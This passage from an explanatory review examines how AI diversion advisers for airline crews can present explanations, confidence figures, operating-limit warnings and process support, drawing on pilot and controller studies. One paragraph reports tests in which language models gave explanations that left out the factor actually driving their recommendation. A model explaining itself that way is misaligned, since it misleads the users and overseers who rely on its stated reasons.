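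Researchers on TAPAS, another European project with controllers, reached a similar view. The European Commission quotes one of them as saying that exhaustive explanations eventually add no value because they are too complex. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reports that experts in other professions also tend to reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. Kong and colleagues, by contrast, class pilots among technically skilled users who require more detailed information than the public. Both could be true if the kind of detail matters. Ternus's pilots asked for more information about the weather and the airport, while the controllers in ARTIMATION objected to a long account of how the algorithm had searched.

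### Whether a person with AI beats the better of the two alone

If explanations and other design features worked well, a person with an AI adviser should outperform both the person alone and the adviser alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments to see whether this happens. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score about 2.3 points less than the better of the two.

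*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis with AI agents, which search for new experiments, extract the results and update the averages with very little human involvement. Its October 2026 figure is a loss of 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps widely with the earlier one, so the new figure isn't evidence that the combinations have become worse, and errors by the agents could also have affected it. But there is no sign that better models have solved the problem.

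It is hard for a person with an aid to do better than both the person alone and the aid alone. Skitka's students only just managed it, although they did clearly better with the aid than without it. Airlines will keep pilots for many reasons besides choosing airports, so an airline considering an adviser mainly needs to know whether crews decide better with it than without it. The stricter comparison shows how much good advice or good human judgement goes unused.

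Within these averages, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who know a task well can recognise bad advice, as participants could on the easy biographies. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this isn't proven. If the pattern holds for pilots, a crew would gain most from an adviser that is somewhat worse than the crew, and would waste some of the advice from one that is much better. An airline would have to test its crews and the adviser separately to know which case applies, and none of the pilot studies above did so.

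### Fluent reasons from a language model

A language model could replace the bar chart with a sentence, such as "I recommend C because it has a long runway, light wind and your airline's mechanics." Pilots could read this quickly and ask a follow-up question. But the model writes both its recommendation and its reasons by producing one likely piece of text after another. Reasons that follow the recommendation may only be the kind of text that usually justifies such a choice, and even if the reasons come first, the recommendation may still depend on something they leave out.

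Developers can test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that affected its recommendation. They might give the model the same facts about the three airports twice, adding the second time that the chief pilot prefers C. If the recommendation changes from B to C but the explanation still mentions only the runway and the wind, it has left out the reason for the change. Researchers have run similar tests on general-purpose language models, including models that write out their reasoning before answering, and have often found such omissions.

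The tool's explanation for recommending airport C could be wrong in two ways. Its facts could be false, which the pilots can discover by checking the runway length and the wind. Or its facts could be true but have little to do with the recommendation, which the pilots cannot discover. False and missing facts matter more for the immediate decision. If C is the best airport, it makes no difference during this flight that the stated reasons did not produce the ranking. It matters later, when a crew that believes the tool ranks airports only by runway, wind and mechanics tries to predict what it will do in fog.

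The greater danger in flight is probably an explanation that is true but incomplete. The sentence about C makes three correct statements but omits the fog, and nothing in its wording would make a busy captain suspicious. People who check claims with a language model face the same difficulty, because a confident wrong explanation may stop them from reading the source that contradicts it. A designer could reduce the risk by placing the original weather report beside the sentence. Seven of the pilots in Ternus's study, which did not involve a language model, asked for direct links to original sources.

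### Readable models only, or evidence on the crew's own choice

Supporters of explanations can point to the mazes, the spelling task and the easy biographies, where people used them to reject wrong advice. Sceptics argue that explanations often persuade people without informing them. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites research in which most participants did not engage with explanations, and those who did became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information. Whether a given explanation helps seems to depend mostly on whether the user can check it.

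Some researchers would avoid post-hoc explanations and allow only interpretable models in high-stakes uses. Their best argument is that the explanation then matches exactly how the model reached its output. An engineer can find the weighted sum's flaw with unusable runways by reading the formula, but might never find it from a Shapley chart. However, an interpretable model may be less accurate.

Suppose the network is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the weighted sum in 88. With the network, the crew that rarely overrides makes 90 correct decisions. If readable weights help that crew catch six of the weighted sum's 12 mistakes, and it wrongly rejects two correct recommendations, it makes 92. If the weights don't help, and the crew overrides at the same rates as before, it makes about 88. The case for readable models in the cockpit therefore depends on pilots using the weights, but Skitka's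 students followed wrong instructions that they could have checked on the same screen. The case is stronger for developers and certifiers, who have months to study a model and whose work benefits every crew.

Miller proposes a tool that gives evidence for and against whatever option the user is considering, without recommending one. He argues that an explained recommendation makes people judge the machine's reasoning when they should be judging the situation. It also gives them little help if they disagree, since an explanation of why B is not the best airport leaves out the reasons B might be a good one. With Miller's tool, if the captain suggested B, the screen would show the long runway in its favour and the gusts close to the crosswind limit against it. If the captain then suggested C, the screen would show the light wind in its favour and the fog forecast against it.

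With no recommendation on the screen, the crew can't follow one blindly, and no first suggestion draws its attention to C. In support, Miller reports that when he described two imaginary advisers during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred the one that always gives its opinion. He had named that adviser Bluster and the other Prudence, which probably influenced the vote. The paper sets out a concept and a research agenda, and its poll measured preferences rather than the quality of decisions.

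Miller's proposal would not remove the need to trust a model either. The model would still determine which facts count as evidence for B and how strongly, and an opaque one could leave out the gusts just as it could leave out the fog. Crews would also give up a recommendation that is right 90 times in 100. Miller limits the idea to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, for which people have time to explore their options. A crew with one failed hydraulic system and 40 minutes to choose fits that description fairly well, but a crew that is losing a second system does not and may reasonably want a single answer. Zhang has since tried a related approach with airline pilots, in which the tool supports the steps that lead to a diversion and gives any recommendation only late in the process.

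## Confidence figures and warnings about operating limits

Explanations help least when a crew can't check them, as with the judgement that C's light wind outweighs its risk of fog. A designer could instead show how likely the advice is to be right, and warn the crew when conditions are unlike those the tool was built for. The crew could then check the advice only on the flights that need it, without following the model's reasoning. But the figure has to be accurate for the flight in progress, and the crew has to respond to it sensibly.

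### Raw scores, probabilities and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the diversion network gives C a raw score of 4, B a score of 2 and A a score of 1. Software often converts such scores into shares:

share of an airport = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the airports)

C gets about 84%, B 11% and A 4%. The formula doesn't use any record of how often the network has been right, although the figures look like probabilities because they add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged but cut C's share to 63%.

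To get a calibrated probability, developers compare the shares with how often the network was right on cases they did not use in training. If the network's first choice was right in 70% of the cases where that choice had a share of about 84%, the screen should show 70%.

A measure of unfamiliarity describes how far the current inputs lie from the training data. The network can still be right about an unfamiliar case or wrong about a familiar one. The shares are a poor substitute for this measure because they add up to 100% for any input. One airport might still get 99% even if a faulty database listed a runway of negative length.

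### Calibrated overall and wrong in storms

A tool is calibrated if, for every confidence c that it shows:

P(advice is right, given stated confidence c) = c

Imagine an adviser that always shows 90%, with these results over 1,000 cases:

| Conditions | Cases | Confidence shown | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 90% | 855 | 95% |
| Storm | 100 | 90% | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

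The adviser meets the definition exactly. On a routine flight, its confidence figure is slightly too low, which does little harm. In a storm, its advice is more likely to be wrong than right, but the crew still sees 90%. Crews are also most likely to need a diversion in a storm.

Developers often summarise calibration by sorting cases into groups and averaging the gaps:

average gap = Σ (cases in group / all cases) · |share right in group − average confidence in group|

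Grouping cases by the confidence shown gives only one group here, with a gap of zero. Grouping them by weather gives a gap of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45, or 9 percentage points. The problem can therefore go unnoticed in the usual summary until somebody separates out the storms.

An improved adviser would show 95% confidence on routine flights and 45% in storms. Crews would then know when to check its advice more carefully, even though it would be no more accurate and no better calibrated by the definition. Getting enough data is the difficulty. With 100 storm cases, the 45% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The margin would grow to about 30 points if only ten storm cases also involved a hydraulic failure, and showing a precise percentage for that combination would be misleading.

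A weather system for American traffic managers provides simpler evidence by continuously calculating how accurate its recent forecasts for 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead were. Some managers display these scores to decide how much to believe the current forecast, according to the *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, a guide for the FAA (Zingale and Woroch, 2019). Diversions are too rare for a diversion adviser to score its own recent advice this way, but it could show scores for the forecasts it depends on.

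### Thirty pilots and an icing aid

Ice on the wing or tail can make an aircraft stall, and the two kinds of stall need roughly opposite recoveries. The pilot lowers the nose for a wing stall and pulls back for a tail stall, so advice that misidentifies the stall can be worse than no advice.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed the icing condition, and nine had one that showed what to do about it. Accurate information from either display helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, especially when the display gave commands.

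McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether confidence information would help pilots. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw continuous updates of its confidence in the current case. The pilots who saw these updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

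*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that the pilots with updated confidence figures were also less prone to automation bias. However, many of them rejected low-confidence advice every time, even when it was right, so some of the reduction in over-reliance came with under-reliance. The lower number of stalls suggests that this trade-off was worthwhile for icing.

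This is the best evidence in favour of confidence figures, because McGuirl and Sarter used professional pilots and measured what happened to the aircraft. The evidence may not fully apply to diversions. A pilot who responds wrongly to icing soon feels the aircraft getting worse and can try the opposite response, but a crew that turns towards the wrong airport may get no sign of the mistake for half an hour.

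### Labels that changed behaviour but not results

Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from confidence labels in their own experiment. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice and advice that was right 75% of the time. For 67 students, a label showed whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the advice was right at exactly those rates.

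| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 88% | 73% |
| With labels, all advice | 89% | 72% |
| "Highly confident" advice | 91% | 64% |
| "Somewhat confident" advice | 87% | 74% |

The students used the labels, since they accepted more of the highly confident advice, whether it was right or wrong. But these averages work out to about 84 or 85 correct choices in 100 for both groups. The students had been right more than 80% of the time in unaided practice, so they could judge most of the advice for themselves. A pilot who can't see the tail has much less evidence for judging advice. Confidence figures may help most when users have little evidence of their own, which is also when they are least able to notice that a figure is wrong.

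Other laboratory results are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues report that Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty when participants judged coloured dots, whether it appeared as a rating, a ratio or a percentage. Studies of alarms with several levels, such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high", found an improvement over alarms with only two.

In the vehicle experiment, showing students how the adviser had calculated each vehicle's score did help. They accepted about 91% of the right advice with this display and 86% without it, and rejected about the same share of the wrong advice either way. They could compare the calculation with a map on the same screen, so the result fits the earlier finding that explanations work when people can check them.

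### What "55%" refers to

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) describes a NASA study that tested showing a probability to pilots on a task much closer to the A320 crew's. Twelve airline pilots worked as ground operators who had to find diversions for six aircraft at a time. A planning tool recommended a runway for each aircraft. In some scenarios it also showed the chance of landing there at the first attempt, such as 55%, and in others it added the reasons.

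That 55% is the estimated chance that a landing attempt will succeed. A busy captain could easily misread it as meaning a 45% chance that the planner has picked the wrong airport, or that the aircraft will crash. A failed attempt normally means going around and trying again rather than crashing.

The pilots checked the airport's weather broadcast or charts for 62–65% of the recommendations shown without a confidence figure, but for only 28–44% of those shown with one. When the figure was high, between 80% and 100%, they also looked at alternatives about half as often as without one. This saved time, but Sadler and colleagues did not test whether the pilots would still have caught a bad recommendation that came with a high confidence figure.

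When the best figure was only 40–65%, the pilots looked at other airports in about three-quarters of cases. They accepted 73–86% of these recommendations, compared with 79–95% of the safer ones. No better runway existed by the planner's calculations, so by those calculations a pilot who went elsewhere chose a higher risk. The pilots seem to have believed the figure but doubted that the planner had found the best option.

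### Knowing where a tool fails

*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, found that they work safely with tools that aren't always dependable because they know when to trust each one. They learn this from daily use and from colleagues, and they also learn to work around the tools' weaknesses. Similarly, Srivastava and colleagues found that people who understood the conditions on Mars became better at recognising where the landing computer failed.

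Training can provide some of this knowledge. In an experiment that Zingale and Woroch describe, novices rerouted simulated air traffic with an adviser that was more reliable for some directions of flight than others. Under heavy workload, those who had learned about this difference did better than those who had not. A line of text on the screen showed which algorithm was in use, but it helped only people who knew what that implied. It might therefore be better to teach crews that the storm adviser is often wrong in storms than that it is right 90% of the time. Diversion crews would have to learn this in training, because they use the tool too seldom to discover it themselves.

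Recent proposals for displays differ on whether to include confidence. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) suggests that in combat a recommendation, a reason, a confidence level and the next action may be more useful than an exhaustive explanation. The default display in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) would show only the planned flight paths and the instructions to issue, with the reasoning available on request. Neither proposal provides evidence about performance, and the second has not yet been evaluated with controllers.

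### Monitoring the operating limits in flight

A confidence figure based on past cases means little when conditions differ from those cases. Designers can therefore add a monitor for the operational design domain, the conditions under which developers have shown that the model works.

In its simplest form, the monitor repeatedly compares each input with a stored limit. For the diversion adviser, it might check the aircraft type, the kind of failure, the age of each weather report and the crosswind at each airport. If the training data contained no crosswind above 35 knots and Airport B now reports 42, the monitor warns that the adviser is outside its operating limits. The wind may hover around 35 knots, so designers usually add a margin or a delay to stop the warning from flickering, though a delay also makes the warning come later.

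TCAS has a simple operating limit. Below about 1,000 feet above the ground, it stops issuing resolution advisories and gives only traffic advisories, because manoeuvring close to the ground has its own dangers.

When the tool is outside its operating limits, its advice may still be right, but the tests no longer support it. The crew should keep flying the aircraft, set the ranking aside and compare the airports using weather reports, charts and fuel figures. If there is no time for that, the crew needs a simple fallback that the airline chose beforehand, such as the nearest airport with a long enough runway. When the warning clears, the crew should assess the new ranking afresh before using it.

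The display can make this easier by showing which limit the flight has crossed and keeping the original data on screen. It should probably also remove the ranking. A crew that has seen C at the top for ten minutes will tend to start from C anyway, and leaving the ranking visible would strengthen that tendency.

A warning also has to attract attention. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants could leave the search for potholes to a drone or do it themselves. When the weather turned bad, the change was obvious on the screen, and an indicator showed that the drone had become much less reliable. Participants who had only the indicator kept relying on the drone. On average, every group became worse at telling good road from bad in the bad weather, but those who also received a cue to reconsider did better than those with only the indicator. The difference was significant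 when the cue was in words, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Unfamiliar inputs that a monitor misses

Besides conditions that nobody listed, a monitor can miss unusual combinations of listed ones. Suppose that in the training data strong wind usually came with good visibility, because fog tends to form in calm air, and that the correlation between the two was 0.8. If w and v are the wind and visibility in standard deviations from their averages, a common measure of distance from the training data is:

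distance = √[(w² − 2 · 0.8 · w · v + v²) / (1 − 0.8²)]

Strong wind with good visibility (w = 2, v = 2) gives a distance of 2.1. Strong wind with poor visibility (w = 2, v = −2), as in blowing snow, gives 6.3. Wind and visibility are each as far from average in one case as in the other, so a monitor that checks one limit at a time would treat the cases alike. A monitor that uses the distance would detect the snow, but someone still has to choose the distance that triggers a warning. A low threshold produces many false alarms, with the effects already described, and a high one misses unusual cases.

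Checking inputs may still not be enough for a model that works from images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that EASA's guidance distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the "situation representation", roughly the model's internal picture of the scene. Engineers have established methods for monitoring the input and the output but not the internal picture. A camera image can look normal and produce a confident estimate even when the network has not detected the features it normally uses. The paper proposes checking for those features inside the network and discarding the estimate if they are absent. Developers first have to find out which features the network relies on, so the method depends on making part of the model less opaque.

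A silent monitor doesn't prove that the advice is good either. The 100 storms in the example were in the adviser's record, so its developers might well have listed storms as an approved condition. The monitor would then stay silent while the advice was wrong more than half the time. Separate accuracy figures for each condition would reveal this, but the crew still needs the monitor for conditions that nobody has recorded.

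### Workload, misreadings and low figures

Confidence figures give a busy crew another number to read, which could add to their workload. In the vehicle experiment, students with labels reported no more workload overall than students without them. They reported more on missions with the less confident label, 4.47 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.18, and took longer to decide. That is roughly what a designer should want, since those missions deserved more thought. But the extra workload and delay would be a real problem if the figure dropped while the crew was already short of time.

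There is better evidence that people misread probabilities. Knecht (2019), in *Exploring General Aviation Pilots' Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather*, warns against assuming that pilots can quickly learn to use displays of the chance of bad weather. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested a tool that estimates the risk of meeting hazardous weather along a flight path. The researchers scored participants' own estimates by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The most accurate version of the tool improved this score by 41% compared with no tool, but participants' estimates were still much worse calibrated than the tool's. A version closer to the accuracy of present forecasts improved the score by only 7%.

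People who know how often a tool is right may still use that figure badly. Zingale and Woroch describe a study by Wiegmann in which participants had to discover for themselves that a tool was right in 80% of trials. Some came to accept about 82% of its advice, apparently to match its accuracy, and did worse than others who accepted about 95%. Like the crew that overrode the diversion adviser at random, they rejected some advice without being able to tell which was wrong.

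Displaying uncertainty can also lower people's confidence without improving their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users felt significantly less confident in their decisions when a forecast showed its uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. Nurse scheduling is very different from flying, but the result is a reason to measure how well crews decide rather than ask how confident they feel.

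The hardest case is a low confidence figure in an emergency. If the A320 is losing its second hydraulic system and the screen shows only "C, 45%", the captain has a reason to doubt airport C but no reason to choose another. If B has a 30% chance of being the right airport and A has 25%, showing all three figures would make clear that C is still the sensible choice.

In their handbook, Zingale and Woroch recommend showing several options when a tool's reliability is low, and fewer, more reliable ones when workload is high. Both recommendations rest largely on experiments with novices, and they conflict in an emergency. Zingale and Woroch suggest that designers estimate the likely workload or let users choose how many options to see, but a crew losing hydraulic pressure has no time to adjust settings. Showing two airports with the main risk beside each might be a workable default, if tests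 showed that it worked for pilots under similar time pressure.

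## Supporting the decision process instead of recommending an answer

Explanations, confidence figures and warnings help a crew judge an answer the tool has given. A designer can also have the tool delay or omit the answer and help the crew work towards a decision. In FORDEC terms, the tool would help the crew establish the facts, identify the options, and weigh the risks and benefits, and the crew would make the choice.

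### Checking an answer or building one

Recommendation-centred support gives pilots a finished answer, which they check by reasoning backwards to the facts. Process-centred support helps with the steps before the answer, so that pilots reason forwards from the situation to their own choice. One form is continuous support, which runs throughout the flight and points out possible problems at nearby airports, even when nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

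Suppose the A320 crew has a recommendation-centred adviser. The pilots don't use it during the cruise. When the hydraulic system fails, they work through the checklist, enter the type of failure on a tablet and see Airport C at the top of a list. They check C and accept it. Unless one of them opens the forecast, they don't learn about the fog, and they may not look at B.

With continuous support, the tablet has shown all three airports for the past hour and marked the wet runway at A, the gusts at B and the fog forecast at C. The pilots have already agreed to go to B if they need to land within half an hour. When the hydraulics fail, they enter the failure, the tool recalculates the landing distances, and the mark on A's runway turns red. The pilots then have to decide between B and C, and they already know about the fog. They haven't started their comparison from C, but they can still choose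 badly, for instance if the tool has no data on something important.

### Four interviews and five guidelines

The research on this idea comes mostly from one group in Munich. *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports interviews with three test pilots and a former airline pilot. The pilots worried about failures in unusual situations and about "clumsy automation", which saves work when there is little to do but adds work when there is a lot. For example, a pilot whose plan has changed may have to dismiss a series of alerts based on the old plan. One interviewee said that if a particular research system for assisting pilots had been a human co-pilot, he would have thrown it off his flight deck because it did not think ahead.

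Zhang and colleagues drew five design guidelines from the interviews:

- Imperfect AI must not increase the pilots' workload.
- The system should help pilots form expectations about its state and give them feedback to compare with those expectations.
- It should explain its output when the output differs from what the pilots expect.
- Pilots should be able to tell the system what they intend without effort.
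- Pilots should be able to bypass, switch off or overrule any AI function without effort.

The advice on expectations came from how pilots read ordinary gauges. One pilot said he does not care whether the hydraulic pressure is 260 or 280 bar, as long as the needle is in the green range. A ranking from an opaque model has no such range, so a pilot has little to compare it with.

The guideline on explanations has a gap, because wrong advice that matches the pilots' expectations would come without an explanation, and nobody is likely to question it. The tool would also have to know what the pilots expect, which usually means asking them. Zhang and colleagues say that all five guidelines still need testing, and none of the four pilots was flying for an airline at the time.

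### Refusing to calibrate trust in an emergency

Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, showed three pilots two mock-ups of a diversion assistant. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other did not rank airports by suitability but placed warnings, called "local hints", beside individual values, for example to flag an unreliable helicopter service at an airport. The pilots watched the researchers use both mock-ups in a scenario where a passenger had a heart attack.

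The researchers then asked the pilots to imagine that the airport that looked best lay in a no-fly zone the tool did not know about. One pilot said he wouldn't use the system if he had such doubts about it: "Then it occupies me more than taking the decision myself." Another said that a system with so much influence on his decisions had to recognise such things. Storath and colleagues concluded that pilots demand "guaranteed trustworthiness" and refuse to calibrate their trust during an emergency.

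A problem with confidence figures and most explanations is that the pilot must still judge how far to trust the tool each time. Developers can't remove that need by guaranteeing the output of an opaque diversion model, because learning assurance covers only performance within listed conditions. They could come much closer to guaranteeing individual facts, such as the length of a runway or the fuel left on arrival. This favours a tool that presents such facts over one that combines them into a verdict.

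Pilots may still do in flight what they say in an interview they would refuse to do. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment had only moments to respond, but they did use a changing confidence figure and stalled less often as a result. Three interviews about a mock-up can't outweigh that result, but they do suggest that airlines would have trouble getting crews to accept a tool they are always instructed to doubt.

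One of the three pilots also gave a legal reason for following advice. If something went wrong, he said, he could show the judge a screenshot from a certified system. A pilot who thinks this way has a reason to follow a recommendation even when he disagrees with it. A list of hints would give him less legal protection, because it clearly leaves the choice to him.

### Adapting an imperfect tool

In the full study, *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight pilots using the same two mock-ups. Some statements from the 2022 paper reappear, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

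Each pilot first described a difficult diversion. One was flying to Hamburg, with Hanover as his planned alternate, when he had to divert. He landed at an airport on the way instead, because half of Hamburg's traffic might also go to Hanover and leave him circling with little fuel and no other options. He added that if the landing gear will not come down, the captain may want to know whether an airport's fire brigade can lay a carpet of foam. He doubted that any system could cover every unusual need like this.

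The pilots also said they prepare for diversions long before an emergency. They load extra fuel if the forecast is bad, keep a second plan ready and check during the flight that it is still valid. They keep checking after they have chosen an airport. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378, from Crete to Hanover, whose landing gear did not fully retract, which increased fuel consumption. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna. The fuel ran out and the aircraft crash-landed short of the runway. A good recommendation when the gear stuck might have helped, but so might a display that kept comparing the remaining fuel with the distance to each airport.

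Seven of the eight pilots said they would use a tool only if they could rely on it. Yet six said they would double-check it, and five said they would make their own decision before consulting it. These attitudes are compatible if the pilots mean to check the airport rather than the software. Reading the forecast for airport C is part of a crew's normal job, but considering whether the algorithm has misjudged C is an extra task.

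Zhang and colleagues explain this as appropriation, in which users adapt a tool to purposes its designers did not foresee. Five pilots wanted to hide airports they had ruled out, and one wanted to add airports further away. Others asked how old the data were or wanted a link to the original report. With such controls, the captain bound for Hamburg could have removed Hanover from the list himself, even though the tool had no information about traffic. Three pilots found the step for setting criteria too complicated, and three said that any such controls must be optional.

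The 2022 paper had suggested that pilots prefer hints to a ranking. In the larger group, five preferred the ranking, two preferred the hints, and five wanted a combination. Four saw no great difference between what the two mock-ups did. No one in the group had operated either mock-up, so their preferences are weak evidence of which design leads to better decisions.

### Thirty-two pilots and four versions

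Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared the designs in a simulator. Thirty-two pilots from four German airlines, nearly all of them first officers, each flew alone in a simulated A320 with a diversion tool on a tablet. Eight pilots used each version:

- The *plain table* listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and fuel on arrival. It was available only after the emergency began.
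- The *recommendations* version was also available only after the emergency began. It ranked the airports, recommended up to three and marked in yellow or red any criterion that an airport barely met or failed. Pilots could edit the criteria.
- The *hints* version showed the table throughout the flight, with coloured marks but no recommendation. In an emergency, the marks changed to suit it.
- The *combined* version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

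The recommendations came from a weighted sum that the researchers had tuned by hand. An airport lost more points for failing a criterion than it gained for exceeding one, which made it harder for good weather to compensate for an unusable runway. The sum had so many criteria that the researchers considered it about as hard to follow as a neural network.

Every pilot faced an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Munich, and the closure of Hamburg about an hour before landing. The Hamburg scenario came from the captain's story in the 2023 interviews. In it, the tool recommended Hanover. Other diverted flights were filling that airport, but the tool had no traffic data. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what the table showed. If a pilot asked about traffic at Hanover, the researchers said the airport was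 running out of space.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots who had only the plain table chose Hanover least often. Pilots with recommendations chose it significantly more often (p = 0.02, one-sided), and the increases with the other two versions were smaller and not significant. For such a small study, this is strong evidence that a recommendation can stop professional pilots from thinking of something the tool leaves out. Two pilots in the recommendations group thought of traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and generated their own options.

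The case for hints is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each version with the plain table but did not directly compare recommendations with hints. The same test gives p = 0.30 for recommendations versus hints and p = 0.16 for recommendations versus the combined version, so chance could easily explain both differences. Only one more pilot thought of traffic with hints than with recommendations.

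The hints also steered pilots. Berlin, a good alternative, had a slightly wet runway, which the tool marked in red. Pilots with the plain table briefly dismissed the wet runway or did not mention it. Many of those with coloured marks said the red was hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway acceptable, and one said it had made him look towards Hanover. A tool can therefore push a crew towards an airport without recommending it, by making the others look worse.

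### Decision times and interrupted preparation

After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than those with the plain table, but this difference missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.066). Pilots with hints were 99 seconds faster than those with the plain table, and those with the combined version were 119 seconds faster.

After the heart attack, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues call this significant, but only at a 10% threshold (p = 0.073). Their plausible explanation is that pilots who had seen the table in normal flight had often already settled on Casablanca for an urgent landing, while pilots with recommendations alone had to start checking it from scratch. Six of the eight pilots with the combined version used the recommendation to confirm an idea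 they already had. When Hamburg closed, the decision was not urgent and the times did not differ significantly.

The researchers were surprised that pilots given only recommendations were no faster than those given hints. Each group had only eight pilots, so the comparison is very imprecise. The 14-second gap after the engine failure has a margin of error of about 89 seconds, so recommendations could make pilots more than a minute faster than hints do, or much slower.

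The comparison was also uneven, because pilots with hints, alone or combined, could study the table before the emergency and the other two groups could not. The clock started only when a pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode, so it did not count this preparation. Continuous support is meant to use quiet minutes in the cruise, which a crew can easily spare. But the pilots might have gained just as much from seeing a plain table early, without any AI. Testing this would require a version that shows the plain table throughout the flight.

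Pilots' preparation did not always help in the emergency. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and the aircraft moved so far in that time that they had to work out their position and options again. Before Hamburg closed, many had looked for somewhere to land quickly, but they then needed an airport with good connections to Hamburg. After interruptions like these, pilots tended to go back to checking the tool's suggestion. The A320 crew would face the same difficulty if the hydraulic checklist took ten minutes. The crew's plan to use B within half an hour would still be useful only if the tool helped them update it quickly.

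### If checking takes as long as deciding

Zhang contends that a recommendation gives people a second task, because they must review the tool's answer as well as make their own decision. If the review takes as long as deciding unaided, the recommendation saves no time, and explaining it better does not address the problem. In that case, designers should support the decision process by helping with its slow part.

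The second task, checking the recommendation, exists only if the crew does it. A crew that accepts every recommendation saves the time checking would take but adds no protection against wrong advice. A crew that already has a plan has less to check, as with Casablanca. So the premise holds mainly for careful crews who see a recommendation before they have formed a view.

How long checking takes is the crux. Suppose deciding unaided takes D minutes and checking a recommendation takes K. The crew accepts a share a of recommendations after checking them, and otherwise starts again from the beginning. Then:

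average time with recommendations = K + (1 − a) · D

The average decision time with a recommendation is shorter than the unaided time D only if the checking time K is less than a · D, where a is the share of recommendations the crew accepts. If an unaided decision takes six minutes and the crew accepts 90% of recommendations, checking saves time as long as it takes less than 5.4 minutes. A three-minute check would bring the average down to 3.6 minutes. Checking therefore cancels the time saved only if it takes nearly as long as deciding, and how long it takes depends on what the crew checks. If the list has ten airports with six factors each, the crew has to look at up to 60 values to confirm that airport C is the *best*, but only six to confirm that it is *good enough*.

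In an urgent case, the crew only needs an option that is good enough. The pilots seemed to work this way after the heart attack, when many considered only the first airport on the list. Recommendations alone were not clearly faster than the plain table, which was sorted by flying time and so already had the nearest airport at the top. When a case is less urgent, crews look for the best option and take longer to check, but the lost time matters less.

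Explanations can make checking faster when they point to something the crew can verify, as in the maze experiments. The coloured criteria in the recommendations version were this kind of explanation, and six of eight pilots still chose Hanover, which they could see met every criterion in the table. No explanation of the score could have included traffic, because the score didn't account for it. The argument is therefore right that explaining the answer doesn't solve the problem of missing factors.

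The pilots' comments also support this approach. Thirty of the 32 said that the greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they now collect from several sources, which even the plain table gave them. Only three wondered why the tool had made a particular recommendation, while 17 asked exactly what its values covered, such as whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve or whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. A designer can answer such questions with clear labels, however opaque the model is.

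There is not enough evidence for the last premise, that supporting the process works better. Zhang suggests that it might also prevent over-reliance from growing with familiarity, because users have to stay engaged when the tool doesn't decide for them, but sessions of about 90 minutes were too short to show this. Over-reliance could also grow. After a year of accurate hints, a crew may read only the coloured cells and treat an unmarked airport as safe, which would be an omission error instead of a commission error. Some pilots in the simulator were already looking for airports without marks.

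### When a recommendation is worth having

The case for a recommendation is clearest under extreme time pressure, such as during a TCAS advisory or when an A320 is losing its second hydraulic system. But the recommendation helps then because the crew follows it with little or no checking, which is acceptable only if the tool is very reliable for that situation.

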